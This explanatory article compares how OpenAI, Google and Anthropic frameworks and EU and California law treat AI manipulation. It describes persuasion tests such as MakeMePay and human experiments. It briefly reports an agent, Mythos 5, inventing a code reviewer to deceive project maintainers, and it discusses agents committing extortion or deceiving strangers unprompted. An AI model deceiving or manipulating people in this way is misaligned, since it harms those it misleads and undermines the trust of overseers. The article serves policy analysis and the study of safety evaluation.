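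Severity is the most difficult criterion to meet, and developers define it very differently:

| Document | How much harm it is concerned with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
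| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |

Internet crime reported to the FBI for 2024 cost $16.6 billion in total, less than a tenth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Marks & Spencer's estimated loss of £300 million, roughly $400 million, would fall short even of the $1 billion in OpenAI's second document. Political manipulation fits these measures even less well, because a rigged election may do great damage without killing anyone or destroying property.

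OpenAI still regulates persuasion to some extent. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will do so through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec says models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet the revised spec.

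Social engineering also still appears in the framework as part of another risk. OpenAI studies whether a model could carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". That risk is only a research category, so it has no threshold of its own, and persuasion is not included even as a research category.

OpenAI may change this again. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still using the existing version to classify its new model, Astra.

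### Back on the list, without a threshold

OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains to regulators how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

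OpenAI describes three levels of ability for the other three risks but none for manipulation, so no test result could show that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

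A scam that uses AI to get a password reset hardly fits OpenAI's examples of manipulation, but it could count as cyber offence if AI allowed it to spread widely. A threat that an AI agent made on its own initiative could count as loss of control, because OpenAI includes autonomous extortion in that category.

### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current version is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model crosses the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of interacting with them, and this can reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Google marks this threshold as exploratory too.

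Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It sets an alert threshold below the actual risk threshold so that it gets a warning before a model reaches the latter. If a model sets off the alert, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has crossed the actual threshold, Google can release it only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. It can keep using the model internally and developing it further without a safety case.

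Google leaves itself considerable discretion. The threshold doesn't specify how many people must change their minds or by how much. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If every developer did this, one developer's weak safeguards could lead the others to weaken theirs.

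"Additional" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. People can already hire canvassers or fraudsters, so a strict comparison would measure how much more harm the model could do than they can. A test that compares the model only with written material can't measure that.

Google recommends only moderate protection against theft because it expects that manipulation will do harm relatively slowly and that society will be able to defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for dropping persuasion, since its criteria require immediate or irreparable harm and it expects society to provide many of the solutions. The companies therefore seem to disagree more about whether a slow harm needs a threshold than about how manipulation works.

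### Anthropic's concern with the model's own aims

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. A model could become far more persuasive than any human without crossing any of these thresholds. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and additional legal requirements in separate documents.

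Manipulation still matters to Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen, which may include evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic is mainly concerned here with what a model might do on its own, rather than how well it would help a criminal persuade people.

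In AISI's tests, the Mythos 5 agent invented a code reviewer. Deceiving the maintainers of one project is far from a global catastrophe, so the incident would not cross this threshold by itself, but it is evidence of the tendency that Anthropic says developers should look for.

Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It says it can't commit on its own to everything it recommends for the whole industry, because less careful developers might overtake one that stopped to add safeguards.

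### Testing on people or on other models

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The system card for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, included results from a test called MakeMePay. GPT-4.5 played a con artist, while GPT-4o played someone with $100 who could give some of it away. GPT-4.5 obtained payments more often than the other models tested, in many cases by asking for just a few dollars.

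Such tests are quick, cheap and safe, and they are useful for noticing when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor. But GPT-4o had no money to lose and no boss to answer to, and it couldn't get tired, call a friend or regret a payment. Models learn to be agreeable in training, so a simulated target may give in to a polite request that a person would ignore. It may also resist a plea that would embarrass a person into paying. The success rate in these tests therefore can't be taken as the rate at which people would be manipulated.

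Simulated targets could still be useful if persuaders ranked in the same order of effectiveness against them as against people. To find out, researchers would have to test the same persuaders on both, using more than a handful of models.

Google's new tests for manipulation also include human participants, according to a company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) links its large experiments on manipulative tactics to the threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in those experiments, had not crossed it. The experiments are much better evidence about people than MakeMePay is, but they involved small stakes and no human persuaders, so they can't establish whether a model would cause severe harm.

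Human experiments are also slow. OpenAI says it now releases models so often that it needs automated tests to keep up. Recruiting thousands of people for every release would be expensive, so a developer that wants to test on humans has to decide which new models are different enough to justify the expense.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Under Article 5, a practice is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

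1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

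The phrase "aim or effect" means a company can't defend itself merely by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the influence that experiments have found. A shop chatbot that secretly promotes certain books may meet the second and third conditions, but buying one of those books rarely causes significant harm. A companion app that delays a goodbye by a minute and a half is probably excluded too, unless the user is already dangerously dependent on it. The Fideuram fraud would fit Article 5 much more easily, if the caller's voice was synthetic. But impersonating a lawyer to steal €95 million was already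 a crime, and a fine for misusing AI is unlikely to deter someone willing to risk prison.

The EU also regulates the most capable models themselves. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assess four systemic risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code's definition covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That could include a bank's chairman. A help desk agent fits the definition less easily, but may be able to give away just as much. OpenAI responded to the code with a document that names the risk and promises more research.

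### Telling people that it is an AI

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to ensure that people talking to an AI system are told it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbots to identify themselves as artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours.

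These laws address only one form of deception. They could stop a legitimate company from passing its chatbot off as a human friend, which would matter a great deal to someone who trusted the chatbot. They don't generally require an assistant to reveal whose interests it serves, and criminals will ignore them.

### Limiting the model or policing its use

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an international panel of experts and backed by more than 30 countries, finds that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. It also finds that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The report came out in February, before AI beat champion debaters in experiments and before AISI's incident. Its finding about real-world use is harder to update because nobody has a reliable count of cases.

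People who see persuasion as a dangerous ability want developers to test for it before release, when they can still change or withhold the model. Monitoring after release can miss slow deceptions such as romance baiting. Developers also can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, so testing before release may be the only opportunity to act.

The opposing view is that the harm in persuasion comes from how it is used. The skill that helps a model argue for a conspiracy theory also helps it talk people out of one, so a developer that removed the skill would lose both uses. A threshold for the most advanced models would also miss many attackers, because small open models can argue persuasively and write tailored phishing emails. Fraud law applies whatever tool the criminal used, and prosecutors didn't need a law on AI to convict Tyler Buchanan of his phishing campaign.

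Fraud law is hard to enforce when the money and the people behind a fraud are abroad, because prosecutors have to find the criminal. It also does not fit an AI agent that deceives strangers without anyone telling it to, since fraud normally requires a person who intended the deception.

Developers could also restrict the methods a model uses to persuade rather than how persuasive it is, for example by telling it to use only accurate arguments, as Costello's team did. A similar rule against false identities would hinder impostors without weakening honest arguments. It would need exceptions for novelists and security testers, who have good reasons to ask a model to play someone else, but a criminal could claim to be either.
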